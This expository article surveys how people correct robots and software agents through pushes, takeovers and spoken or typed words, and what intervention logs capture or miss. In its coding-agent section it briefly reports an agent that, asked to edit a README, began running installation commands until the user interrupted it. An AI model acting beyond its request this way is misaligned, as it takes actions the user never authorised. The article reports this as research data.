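# Spoken and Typed Corrections as a Record of Why a Person Intervened

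## Interventions, their logs, and what people say when they intervene

People watching a robot or software agent can intervene when it goes wrong by stopping it, taking over its controls, pushing it aside, or telling it what to do differently. Developers often store these interventions and train the next version of the machine on them. They usually store the movements of the machine and the person, and when each occurred. A smaller body of work, mostly from 2022 onwards, also includes corrections, which are what the person says or types to change the machine's behaviour, during the task or just after a failure.

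A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, on a path that runs over an open laptop. The person at the desk silently pushes the arm to the left until the mug is clear of the laptop, then lets go. This is a physical correction. The person could also say "stay away from the laptop" while pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested the silent version with ten people and a seven-joint arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The spoken version is close to the test scene in *Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), where an arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and each demonstrated path comes with a sentence of instruction.

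A log of interventions has one row per time step. In the notation of Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, a row holds the observation, the robot's action, the human's action (empty when nobody intervenes) and a flag that is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise. The software in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) writes such a row every 0.2 seconds and adds the state that follows. For the mug, with made-up values, the rows look like this:

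| Moment | Observation | Robot's action | Human's action | Flag | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either push | Mug 10 cm short of the laptop | 2 cm forward | empty | 0 | none |
| Silent push | Mug at the laptop's edge | 2 cm forward | 6 cm left | 1 | none |
| Push with words | Mug at the laptop's edge | 2 cm forward | 6 cm left | 1 | "stay away from the laptop", 4.1 s to 5.3 s |

Without its last column, the table would be an action-only log, and the two pushes would have identical rows. The words column follows *NatSGD* (2024), a robot dataset that stores the text of each spoken command, with its start and end times, alongside the robot's trajectory. The times matter because, at five rows a second, the sentence about the laptop spans six rows, and someone has to decide which of them it refers to.

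The "human's action" column means different things in different systems. In the experiment by Losey and colleagues, the arm moves under the sum of the person's push and the torque from its own motors. In the takeovers that Li and colleagues describe, the human's action replaces the robot's, which the software computes but never executes.

"Stay away from the laptop" can sound like a reason, but it is a command. It names the object that mattered, which the push alone does not. The person may have feared a spill, or the arm may have been blocking the screen. Most listeners assume the person feared a spill and hardly notice that they are assuming it. The command is different from both a stated reason, which is the part of a correction that says why the change is wanted (such as "the mug has no lid"), and an inferred reason, which a listener guesses from the command. An inferred reason may well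 be right, but if a log stores it as the person's own words, readers can't tell that it was a listener's guess.

### Policies, rewards and confounded features

A policy is a function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of a person who demonstrates the task. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so a policy that drifts off course soon meets situations that no demonstration covered. One remedy, the DAgger algorithm, has an expert review the situations the policy reached and label each with the right action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* that people are poor at this because they steer their own movements by immediate feedback, which they don't have in hindsight. Learning from interventions avoids labeling in hindsight. The person takes over from the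 running policy when it seems necessary, and the takeover becomes training data. Most rows in the resulting log still have an empty human action. Li and colleagues warn against treating those rows as approved, since a robot's action can be mediocre and nobody steps in.

Other systems try to learn what the person values, and work out the actions from that. A reward function scores behaviour, and the usual form is a weighted sum of features, measurable properties such as the distance to the laptop or the height above the table. Losey and colleagues write it as

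r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

where φ is the list of feature values, each between 0 and 1, θ is the list of weights, and the last term is a penalty on the force u that the person has to apply. Only the person knows θ, and each push is evidence about it. In the mug scene Hwang and colleagues use five features: distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, plus the orientation of the mug. A person may want more of a feature, want less of it, or not care. That gives 242 possible preferences, leaving out the one in which nothing matters, and many of them fit a single shove to the left.

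More pushes do not always narrow down which feature mattered, because features can be confounded, meaning that they occur together in the data. If the laptop always stands at the right-hand end of the desk, every push away from the laptop is also a push away from that end of the desk. Imitation learning researchers call it causal confusion when a policy learns the wrong feature, and *CIVIL* (2025) presents this as a basic limit on learning from actions alone. The problem is harder when the robot cannot sense the relevant feature. If the person pushed because the mug was hot, and the robot has cameras but no thermometer, the mug's temperature is missing from every row of the data.

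Two kinds of robot controller already accept words as input. The first, a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor actions. In the VLAs that *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examines, an action is seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. In the second kind, a high-level policy chooses a short verbal command based on the scene, such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy carries it out. A person's words can replace the high-level policy's command, as in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The log of corrections in that paper records the observation and the person's words but not the action.

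### When people step in

In the *Q-OIL* (2026) study, eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when progress had stalled, but their actions scored higher than the robot's on a reference measure of action quality in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. A log of actions alone is therefore a noisy record even of what the person wanted done, let alone why.

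Users of web agents have more varied motives. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), they stepped in to fix mistakes, to break an agent out of a loop, to prevent steps they could not undo, and to act on preferences they had never stated. Someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think about the brand until the agent picks the wrong one. A log of clicks would then show one tube replaced by another with a different brand, price and perhaps size, which is the confounding problem again. When a user stops the agent before it makes a mistake, the log has no record of that mistake.

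People direct coding agents by typing, so the logs contain plenty of their words. Researchers' labels for these messages mostly describe what the person did to the agent's work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) distinguishes users who corrected, rejected, interrupted or redirected the agent. *SWE-chat* (2026) labels corrections, rejections, failure reports and hard interruptions. A message with any of these labels may or may not contain a reason. In one hard interruption from *SWE-chat*, a user had asked for a change to a README file, the text file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the original request again, word for word. The reason is easy to guess by comparing the request with the commands, but the repeated message doesn't state it.

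### Corrections sorted by content

Corrections differ in how much of the "why" they leave to the listener. Here are six kinds, all for the mug on its way over the laptop:

| Kind | Example | What the listener must add to reach a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "No" | Which part was wrong (path, speed, object or the whole task), and then why |
| Motion command | "Left" | What the person wants to avoid on the right, or to reach on the left |
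| Change of target | "Put it on the shelf" | What makes the shelf better than the desk |
| Manner | "Slower" | What the speed puts at risk |
| Constraint | "Stay away from the laptop" | What harm closeness would do, and so whether an empty mug may pass |
| Stated reason | "The mug has no lid" | Nothing about the why, but the listener must now work out what to do |

In the last row, unlike the others, the person gives only a reason. This leaves the action open, so the arm could go round the laptop, slow down, or put the mug down and wait. A correction would be most useful to a learner if it gave both the action and the reason, and people do sometimes combine kinds of correction. A user of Liu and colleagues' system stops the robot and tells it to move to its left to pick up the tomato sauce. That correction contains a refusal, a motion command and a purpose, but the purpose is the task the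 robot already had, so it adds little as a reason.

A listener can need a good deal of context to understand a command, even before considering the reason for it. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put scissors in a drawer. The listener must know whose right is meant to follow "Move a little bit to the right", what the previous movement was to follow "A bit more", and what the robot's plan is to follow "You should open the drawer first". Zha and colleagues class the drawer sentence as high-level, along with other constraints and preferences, and the two about movement as low-level.

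The drawer sentence is also an example of an inferred reason. The robot has one arm, so it cannot open a drawer while it holds the scissors, but the user does not say this. A large language model infers a general constraint from the exchange, roughly that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time, and the system stores it for later tasks. Here the guess is correct, and more useful than the command. But the constraint is the model's explanation of the command, and the system would store a wrong guess in the same form.

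It is harder to establish how people talk when nobody restricts them. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) had 42 people direct a "trainee robot", played by a human actor, to put twelve items of clothing into four baskets. For 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately made errors on six of the items. People said "no", or "No, not that one" when they saw an error coming. They repeated themselves, spoke louder, and gave more exact locations, in one case specifying an angle of 45 degrees. Some tried to explain the error. For example, one participant who had a garment thrown at them answered, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket." When a correction failed, people mostly added detail about what to do.

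The participants read the right basket for each item off a screen, so they had no reason of their own to give, and the experiment is not evidence that people rarely give reasons. The robot-arm experiment by Losey and colleagues has the same limit, because the experimenters chose the objective and showed participants the path they should aim for. Both designs let researchers check whether a correction worked, but they also remove the private motive that a stated reason would reveal.

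### From edited plans to training data

Work on language corrections for robot arms has moved quickly. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) used sentences to edit a planned path. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) presented LILAC, a system for correcting a robot in real time. Work by Broad and colleagues was a forerunner. Later in 2023, OLAF (Liu and colleagues) and DROC (Zha and colleagues) kept corrections and learned from them. YAY Robot (Shi and colleagues) and *RT-H* (2024) turned corrections into training data for larger controllers. CorrectVLA (Kwon and colleagues) dates from August 2026.

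Nearly all of these systems collect commands. LILAC handles directions ("to the left") and references to objects ("towards the blue marker"). RT-H stores short phrases that describe a motion. OLAF's users say what the robot should have done instead. YAY Robot accepts freer requests, such as using a sponge to open a bag wider or putting more M&M's in the trail mix, but these are also commands given without reasons. CorrectVLA reduces each clause of a sentence to an axis of movement, a direction, a size and a time window, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting adjustment carries no semantics. DROC comes closest to keeping reasons, but it infers some of them. The focus on commands is probably partly practical, since a controller can act on "left" at once but needs a step of reasoning before it can act on "the mug has no lid".

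The clearest exceptions come from demonstrations, where a person shows the whole task rather than interrupting a machine. Hwang and colleagues use the sentence that accompanies a demonstration to identify which parts of the scene matter. In *CIVIL*, teachers show what to do and also why, using physical markers and spoken remarks to point to the features behind their choices. Even there, "why" means what the teacher was attending to. From the sample remark, "pick up the cup", the robot can learn that the cup matters but not what the teacher wants it for.

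## What a log of actions alone leaves undetermined

The standard model of a physical correction comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017). Traditional controllers treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm gave way, then returned to its original path once the person let go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence about θ, the weights in the person's reward function.

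A push acts on one point of a path for a moment, so the robot first has to estimate the whole path that the person wanted. It takes the path it had planned, ξR, and bends it in the direction of the force, moving the neighbouring points along smoothly. The result is the person's path, ξH. The model gives this path a probability of roughly

P(ξH | ξR, θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)] − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²)

Here Φ adds up each feature along a path. The first term is what the person gains, by their own weights, when their path replaces the robot's. The second is an effort penalty that grows with the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily it counts. People are therefore most likely to make corrections that gain them a lot with little effort.

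To learn from the push, the robot looks for weights that make it likely without straying far from its previous estimate. The effort cost doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the calculation, and the rule that remains is short:

new θ = old θ + α [Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)]

where α sets the size of the step. If the person's path keeps the mug farther from the laptop than the robot's path did, the weight on distance from the laptop goes up.

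### Why one push changes several weights

The rule applies to every other feature too, and a push changes most of them. The table below uses made-up values, scaled between 0 and 1, for the silent shove to the left, with α set to 1. The laptop is at the right end of the desk.

| Feature | Robot's path | Person's path | Weight change, all features | Weight change, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
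| Distance from the laptop | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Distance from the desk's right-hand end | 0.30 | 0.72 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Distance from the person | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Uprightness of the mug | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0 |

The fourth column shows the preferences inferred from this one shove: the mug should keep away from the laptop and from the end of the desk, pass closer to the person, and tilt. The person wanted only the first of these. Pushing a seven-joint arm sideways without twisting it is hard, and the rule counts the twist as a preference. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature coupling and gives the example of a driver who nudges the steering wheel, who could want to avoid a construction zone, change lanes or stay near a puddle.

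In 2018 Bajcsy, Dragan and two co-authors proposed that when a person pushes a robot to correct it, the robot should update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. People taught the robot better this way, especially when several features needed changing, according to the abstract in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

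Losey and colleagues tested this with a simulated person whose corrections tended to pull the mug towards their own body. The person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight changed, and 3.56 when only one did. They spent the extra steps undoing a preference for closeness that they had taught the robot by accident.

The results with twelve human participants were more mixed. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both the mug's tilt and its height above the table, the one-feature rule produced better final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, the one-feature rule helped keep the tilt weight correct but learned the height weight less accurately than the rule that updated every weight. There was no significant difference between the rules in the time participants spent or the force they used.

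The one-feature rule works when accidental changes are smaller than the intended one, but a confounded feature can change as much as the one that matters. In the table, distance from the desk's end changed by 0.42 and distance from the laptop by 0.40, so the rule changes the wrong weight.

One participant in Losey and colleagues' ten-person experiment remarked that the robot seemed to "quickly figure out what I cared about", but the robot had only one weight to learn in each task. The researchers had already specified what the person cared about, so the robot only had to learn how much the person cared about it. The experiment can therefore make learning from pushes look easier than it is.

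### Confounded features, missing features and hidden cues

The robot described in the table has a feature for the laptop. In other cases, the deciding feature is visible in the camera images but missing from the robot's list of features, or no sensor records it. Words help in all three cases, but to very different degrees.

When features are confounded, a learner can rely on the wrong one without any sign of error. The best-known example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A driving policy learns from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking from the light and never learn to look for pedestrians. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. A policy that never saw the light would drive better, so extra information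 can make a learner worse.

A few words help most when a push could be about either of two features that the robot can already measure. "Stay away from the laptop" identifies which one. The speaker doesn't have to give a reason, or specify a distance, since the push gives some idea of how far to stay away.

The robot's list of features can also be too short, a problem that *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses. Suppose the list includes tilt and height but not the laptop. The robot can explain the push only in terms of tilt and height, so it may conclude that the person likes tilted mugs. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot compares its hypotheses only with one another and never checks whether all of them may be wrong.

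*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) recounts that Bobu and co-authors later weighted each correction by how well the robot's current hypotheses could explain it. With this weighting, a robot would learn little from the push. That is better than learning something false about tilt, but the robot would still carry the next mug over the laptop.

Some systems learn the missing feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot that detects that its list of features is incomplete asks the person for feature traces, which are guided movements that demonstrate one feature, such as horizontal distance from a laptop, rather than the whole task. The person still has to work out which feature is missing and demonstrate it, so the robot learns the feature without words, but from these new movements rather than from the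 original push. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) drops the list and learns a reward directly from physical input. Its example is a factory arm that assembles chairs but has no predefined features for the chair's orientation or the attachment of its legs.

Dropping the list avoids the problem of a missing feature but introduces many more possible confounders. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* warns that a flexible function can usually fit the same demonstrations in many ways. Here, anything in the image that varies with the laptop's position could take its place.

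When a person names the laptop, the robot learns that its list has a gap and that the gap concerns laptops. It then needs a way to find laptops in its images, which a modern vision model can often supply, and a format that can hold what the person said. Kwon and colleagues criticize their own system for lacking such a format, since it turns sentences into small adjustments of the arm's motion. Over 70 percent of the failing instructions they examined lacked the right target or plan. No small adjustment of motion can express "the other bowl", so the system discards that information when a person supplies it.

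Hidden cues are the hardest case. Someone who wasn't there can help tell them from missing features by reviewing the robot's recordings. If that person can find the deciding feature in the footage, it was only missing from the list of features. A hidden cue, such as the heat of a mug that was too hot to pass to a child, can't be seen in ordinary video.

If the person says "it's too hot", the log contains the cue. That helps whoever analyses the log and explains why two pushes that look the same in the data may deserve different responses. But the next time the robot picks up a mug, it still has no thermometer, and nobody has yet told it whether the mug is too hot. Someone can add a thermometer, have the robot ask about the temperature, or choose a cautious rule for all mugs. The robot could also learn to look for steam, if the cameras can see it, though steam and heat don't always go together.

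### Measuring what the words add

Information theory has a quantity for what the words contribute in each of these cases, the conditional mutual information:

I(U; L | O, A) = H(U | O, A) − H(U | O, A, L)

U is what the person acted on, such as the laptop, the end of the desk or the heat. L is what the person said, which may be silence. O is what the robot's sensors recorded, and A is the actions of the robot and the person, including their timing. The vertical bar means "given". H is entropy, the average uncertainty about something, in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The formula takes the uncertainty about U that remains after reading the whole action-only log and subtracts the uncertainty that remains after reading the words as well.

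How much a correction tells us depends on what the log leaves undetermined. Suppose that the laptop and the end of the desk are equally likely explanations for the silent push, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. "Stay away from the laptop" removes that bit. "Left" adds nothing, because the push already showed the direction. If the question were whether the person also meant to tilt the mug, "left" would help, since it suggests that the tilt was an accident.

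The definition also separates stated reasons from inferred ones. If a language model generates "the person feared a spill" from the log, the guess depends only on O and A, so its contribution is zero. The guess may still be useful because it can draw on general knowledge that a robot's learning rule may lack, such as the fact that coffee damages laptops. But that knowledge adds no evidence about this person at this moment.

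A high value doesn't guarantee that the robot will perform better. The formula gives the most that an ideal listener could extract from the words, and a real learner may extract much less. A sentence about a hidden cue, such as "it's too hot", can also score as highly as any sentence about a laptop, even though the robot still can't sense the heat.

### A hazard only the overseer sees

This example shows how much damage a hidden cue can do, even in a log with no errors. A robot carries mugs in 1,000 runs while an overseer watches. In 100 of them, the mug's handle has a crack that the overseer can see but the robot's sensors do not record. The overseer stops 90 of these 100 runs and also stops 90 of the 900 safe runs for other reasons. The reward for continuing is 10 if the mug is sound and −100 if it is cracked. The reward for stopping is 0 if the mug is sound and −5 if it is cracked, because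 someone has to replace it.

| Overseer's choice | Cracked mug | Sound mug | Average payoff in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90 runs at −5 | 90 runs at 0 | −2.5 |
| Continue | 10 runs at −100 | 810 runs at 10 | 8.66 |

A developer who has only the actions and payoffs will compare the two averages and conclude that the robot should continue. That conclusion is wrong for a robot that cannot see cracks and will work without an overseer. The overseer had already removed most of the cracked mugs from the runs that continued, so only 1.2 percent of the mugs in those runs were cracked, compared with 10 percent of all mugs.

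The crack is what Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call an unobserved confounder, meaning something outside the data that affects both the choice and the outcome. They explain the resulting error with sailors and scurvy. The health of the sailors who happened to eat fruit is one quantity, and the health of all the sailors if everyone had to eat fruit is another. The developer has the first kind of number, an average over the runs in which the overseer chose to continue, and needs the second, an average over all mugs if the robot always continues:

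E[payoff | do(continue)] = P(crack) × E[payoff | continue, crack] + P(no crack) × E[payoff | continue, no crack]

E means the expected value, P is a probability, and "do" marks a choice that someone imposes on every run. Continuing has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and stopping has one of 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5, so stopping is now slightly better. A log ten times as long that still left out the cracks would not have shown this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 8.66.

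Spoken reasons let the developer label only the runs that the overseer stops, because people explain a stop when they make one but hardly ever announce that they are not stopping. If the overseer says "the handle is cracked" at 90 of the stops and something else at the other 90, the developer can label those 180 runs. The overseer says nothing during the other 820 runs, which include all ten cracked mugs that the overseer missed or let pass. The developer therefore has no labels for the runs that show what happens when the robot continues with a cracked mug.

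With payoffs this regular, the developer could find the ten runs by looking for −100. Real harm is usually less regular. Suppose a cracked handle holds nine times out of ten, with the usual payoff of 10, but the tenth mug breaks over a laptop, with a payoff of −1,090. The average for cracked mugs is still −100. The silent part of the log now holds one disaster and 819 ordinary successes, and the developer can't tell from the payoffs which nine of those successes involved cracked mugs.

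If the developer assumes that silence means no crack, they count 90 cracks in 1,000 runs, a rate of 9 percent. Even if an engineer supplies the correct average loss from continuing with a cracked mug, continuing now comes to 0.1 and stopping to −0.45, so the calculation again favors continuing. The two options break even at a crack rate of about 9.5 percent, and ten unlabelled runs are enough to move the estimated rate across that point.

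Half the stopped runs involved a crack, so a truthful spoken reason supplies one bit at each stop, or 0.18 bits per run over the whole log. The uncertainty in the silent runs is 0.08 bits per run. The reasons therefore remove about 70 percent of the uncertainty that the actions left, but the decision depends on the remaining 30 percent. Mutual information does not reflect this because it weights every bit equally, however serious a mistake would be.

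An auditor can supply the missing information by inspecting a random sample of the silent runs for cracks, or by asking the overseer at random moments whether anything is wrong. The sample has to be large because cracks are rare among these runs. A random sample of 82 of the 820 runs would miss all ten cracked mugs about 35 percent of the time.

The alternative is to assume how often the overseer catches a crack. If staged tests with deliberately cracked mugs show a catch rate of 90 percent, then 90 cracks mentioned aloud imply 100 in total, which again gives the right answer. This is easier than an audit, but the result is sensitive to the assumed rate. At 95 percent, the estimate falls to about 95 cracks, just under the break-even rate, and continuing again looks like the better choice. People may also behave differently in staged tests, where they know to expect cracks.

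The problem gets worse as the overseer gets more careful, because the log then contains less evidence of what would have happened without intervention. If a perfect overseer stops the robot on all 100 cracked mugs, the log contains no run in which the robot continued with one. The adjustment needs the average payoff of such runs, and labelling every run would not help, because the outcome never occurred. The average has to come from outside the log, perhaps from a simulation, a bench test or an engineer's estimate.

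Even a correct adjustment has limited value to a robot that cannot see the crack. Its best fixed choice, always stopping, is worth −0.5 per run. The overseer's decisions, mistakes included, averaged 6.65, and a robot that detected every crack and stopped only for those would average 8.5. In this example, the most useful response to the words "the handle is cracked" is to find a sensor that detects cracks or to keep the overseer.

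### What actions can recover without words

The simplest way to separate confounded features in a silent log is to collect more varied data. If the laptop spends a day at the left end of the desk, a push away from the laptop is no longer also a push away from the right end, so the two explanations can be told apart. De Haan and co-authors apply the same principle by letting candidate policies act, or by consulting the expert, to find out which features matter. But someone has to arrange the variation, and it is hard to think of everything that might have mattered. More variation doesn't help if the observations leave out the cue. If the person pushes differently for hot and cold mugs but the log doesn't record temperature, the pushes just look inconsistent.

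The timing of an intervention is also evidence, and any log with timestamps already records it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot arm from seven measures of its motion, including its distance from the goal, how directly it was heading there, and how easily an observer could tell where it was going. To infer where the person wanted the gripper to go, they used the model to calculate how likely an intervention at that moment would have been for each possible position, and favoured the positions that made it likely.

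The timing of a correction improved the estimate of the goal early on, when the robot had only the beginning of the correction. It also helped show which aspects of the motion prompt people to step in. It added little to precise constraints on the task once the robot knew where the person had let go of the gripper. "Goal" here means a position in space, and the seven candidate causes were all measures of the arm's movement. Timing can suggest that a person intervened because the arm was going the wrong way, but it cannot identify a reason outside those seven.

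When people intervene also depends on how competent the robot seems. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the common assumption that people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from their own. Wang and colleagues report that people tended to step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. An early intervention might therefore reflect either a serious error or the person's higher expectations of the robot.

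A follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), makes fuller use of the moments before the intervention. It turns each of 876 corrections from 120 people into a set of comparisons. It ranks the corrected path above the one the robot would have followed. It also ranks earlier moments before the intervention above later ones, on the theory that people watch a robot's behaviour get worse until they lose patience. Another version allows for behaviour that improves to a peak and then declines.

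The comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and those from before it were good for predicting when people would step in. Combining them worked well for both, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This is a gain from data that most systems ignore. However, the goals were points on a grid covering 40 by 60 centimetres, so the method recovers where the person wanted the arm to go but not why.

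Wang and Fitzgerald also describe work by Spencer and colleagues that learns from the absence of interventions, treating what a person allows as acceptable. This is often reasonable, and it makes some use of the many rows in which nobody acts. In the mug example, it would count the ten cracked mugs that the overseer didn't stop as ten approvals.

The comparisons from before an intervention work only if the robot's behaviour got worse in a way the log can show. If the arm is halfway across the desk when a person notices that the mug has no lid and intervenes, the arm's movement has not changed. The learner will still assign falling values to that stretch of the path, and the robot may learn to avoid a good route.

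## Applying a correction while the robot is moving

A robot can act on a correction at once without learning anything from it. The most direct way is to let each new sentence replace the last. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) did this with a robot arm that pushes plastic blocks around a table. Its policy follows whatever the person last said and chooses a new movement five times a second. The policy could carry out an estimated 93.5 percent of 87,000 commands, based on trials of 20 of them. On long tasks, such as making a smiley face out of the blocks, the operator succeeded 85 percent of the time when free to speak at any moment, but only 25 percent when they had to choose all the commands in advance.

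To train that policy, the researchers recorded 2,700 hours of people operating robots. Other designs need far less data because they add language corrections to a control method that already works, such as a motion planner, a joystick or a trained policy.

### Words as a cost for a motion planner

A motion planner searches for movements with a low total cost. In the system by Sharma and colleagues, the cost starts out as the distance to the goal plus penalties for collisions and for bending the joints too far. When the user gives a correction, a neural network takes the sentence, a picture of the scene from above and the robot's position. It produces a cost map, which gives every position in the picture a number for how undesirable it is, and a similar map for speed. It also produces a mask of ones and zeros that marks which positions the correction covers. The planner multiplies the map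 by the mask and adds the result to its total:

new cost = distance to goal + safety penalties + (cost map × mask)

The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. If the mask is all ones, as for "stay away from the laptop" or "go slower", the system treats the correction as a constraint and keeps it permanently. If the mask picks out a path, as for "go to the left of the bottle", the system treats the correction as an intermediate goal. It switches off the original goal until the robot has nearly reached the intermediate one, then switches the original back on and drops the correction.

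In a made-up example, the planner gives the mug's direct route a penalty of 20 and a detour round the laptop a penalty of 35, so it takes the direct route. "Stay away from the laptop" adds 30 to the direct route and 5 to the detour. The totals are now 50 and 40, and the planner switches to the detour. But the correction doesn't rule out the direct route. If the shortest detour came to 60, the mug would still pass over the laptop. The added penalty depends on the distance from the laptop and is the same for a full mug as for an empty one. Someone who knew that the mug was full and had no lid would want a much larger penalty, but the system can't take that into account.

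Sharma and colleagues trained the network on simulated scenes with two grocery items each, using sentences built from templates. The planner alone got stuck 6.4 percent of the time, in places where reaching the goal meant first moving away from it. One correction got the robot to its goal in 81 percent of these cases, and allowing a second raised that to 93 percent. The robot already had the right goal in all of them, and the corrections told it how to get out of a dead end, so these results are weak evidence about corrections that express a preference.

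When the researchers removed the goal's coordinates and relied on the words alone, the success rate was 95 percent for sentences about staying away from an object, 45 percent for sentences about going to the left of one, and 20 percent for sentences about going behind one. If the scene contained two objects of the same kind, the network drew paths to both.

A correction can leave out the reason for it. In one demonstration, a real robot arm was passing dangerously close to some glass containers on its way to put an object in a mug. The user's correction, "go through the bottom of spam", took the arm past a can of Spam and away from the glass, but it did not mention the glass or the risk of breaking it. This arm's planner checked for collisions with the table but not with objects, so the containers were safe only as long as the route past the can happened to avoid them. "Stay away from the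 glass" would have been a better correction if the network could recognise the containers. In a separate test, the network followed references to only four of ten objects it had not seen in training.

Researchers still use this approach, and a language model can now write the constraint as code. In *Don't Do That!* (2025), the model turns a prohibition in ordinary language into a short Python function that returns true or false, and a mobile robot's path planner uses the function to rule out locations. The planner can't enter a ruled-out location to avoid a long detour, as it could if the prohibition were only a cost. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists constraints and cost functions among the current ways for a model to guide a robot's motion.

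### Words that change what a joystick does

Someone who operates a robot arm from a wheelchair may have a joystick with two axes, while the gripper can move along three axes and turn about three more. The ordinary solution is to control two of the six at a time and keep switching between them, which is tiring and imprecise. In LILAC, the system by Cui and colleagues, the user's words change what the joystick's two axes do. The arm's movement is

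a = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the positions of the joystick on its two axes, and b₁ and b₂ are directions of movement, each a list of six numbers. The model sets b₁ and b₂ from the words and, when relevant, the positions of the arm and the objects. The person sets z₁ and z₂ by hand.

After the user gives the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pressing the joystick down moves the gripper towards the book, and holding the joystick up and to the left carries the book to the shelf. The gap on the shelf is only a few millimetres wider than the book, and the book arrives at slightly the wrong angle. The user says "tilt down a little bit", and pressing left now tilts the gripper. The user controls the amount of tilt with the joystick, so the system doesn't need to work out how much "a little bit" is. Once the book is level, the user presses a button to remove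 the correction, and the joystick controls return to what they were before.

To interpret a correction, LILAC finds the most similar sentence in its training data and uses that in place of the user's own. It uses GPT-3 to classify whether the sentence depends on where things are. "To the left" doesn't, unlike "towards the blue marker", so one recorded example of it is enough for every scene. As a result, the researchers needed only 50 demonstrations across five tasks, plus a set of corrections recorded in under two hours. However, the lookup limits what a user can usefully say. The training sentences are all instructions or commands, so LILAC would replace "The mug has no lid" with whichever of those is closest.

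Twelve students tried LILAC alongside a policy that followed instructions by itself and an earlier form of shared control that accepted no corrections. They grasped more objects and finished more tasks with LILAC, and they preferred it on six of seven survey questions. The study did not include ordinary joystick control, but Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues had compared it with LILAC in an earlier test with five people, described in *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections*. Joystick control succeeded almost as often as LILAC in that test, although people's inputs were much jerkier.

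Some of the twelve students also stayed in correction mode for most of the task and moved the arm one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues comment that this turned LILAC into little more than ordinary control of the gripper. So part of its advantage over the other two systems may have come simply from letting people control single axes, with words used to switch between them.

LILAC interprets each correction separately, so it can't follow "undo that" or "no, the other way". Users also disagreed about whether "tilt" and "rotate" referred to their own point of view or the robot's. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes a more recent system in which the operator names a target. The system finds the target in the scene and pulls the operator's hand-guided movements towards it. As in LILAC, the operator supplies the movement and the words affect only how the system assists.

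### One sentence as a nudge to a trained policy

Kwon and colleagues' CorrectVLA works with a frozen policy, meaning its training is over and the person's corrections do not change it. The person watches a recording of a failed attempt and writes one sentence about it. The system applies that sentence as the robot moves in later attempts at the same task.

Kwon and colleagues first asked which failures a sentence like this could fix. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. One annotator went through every instruction that had failed at least once, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, and gave each a failure mode:

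| Failure mode | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | The policy misreads a relative position, for example by taking "the middle bowl" to mean the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | It picks up the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right object but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
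| Multi-step planning | It completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

Execution misalignment is the only case in which the policy has both the right target and the right plan, so Kwon and colleagues expected a small change in movement to help only there.

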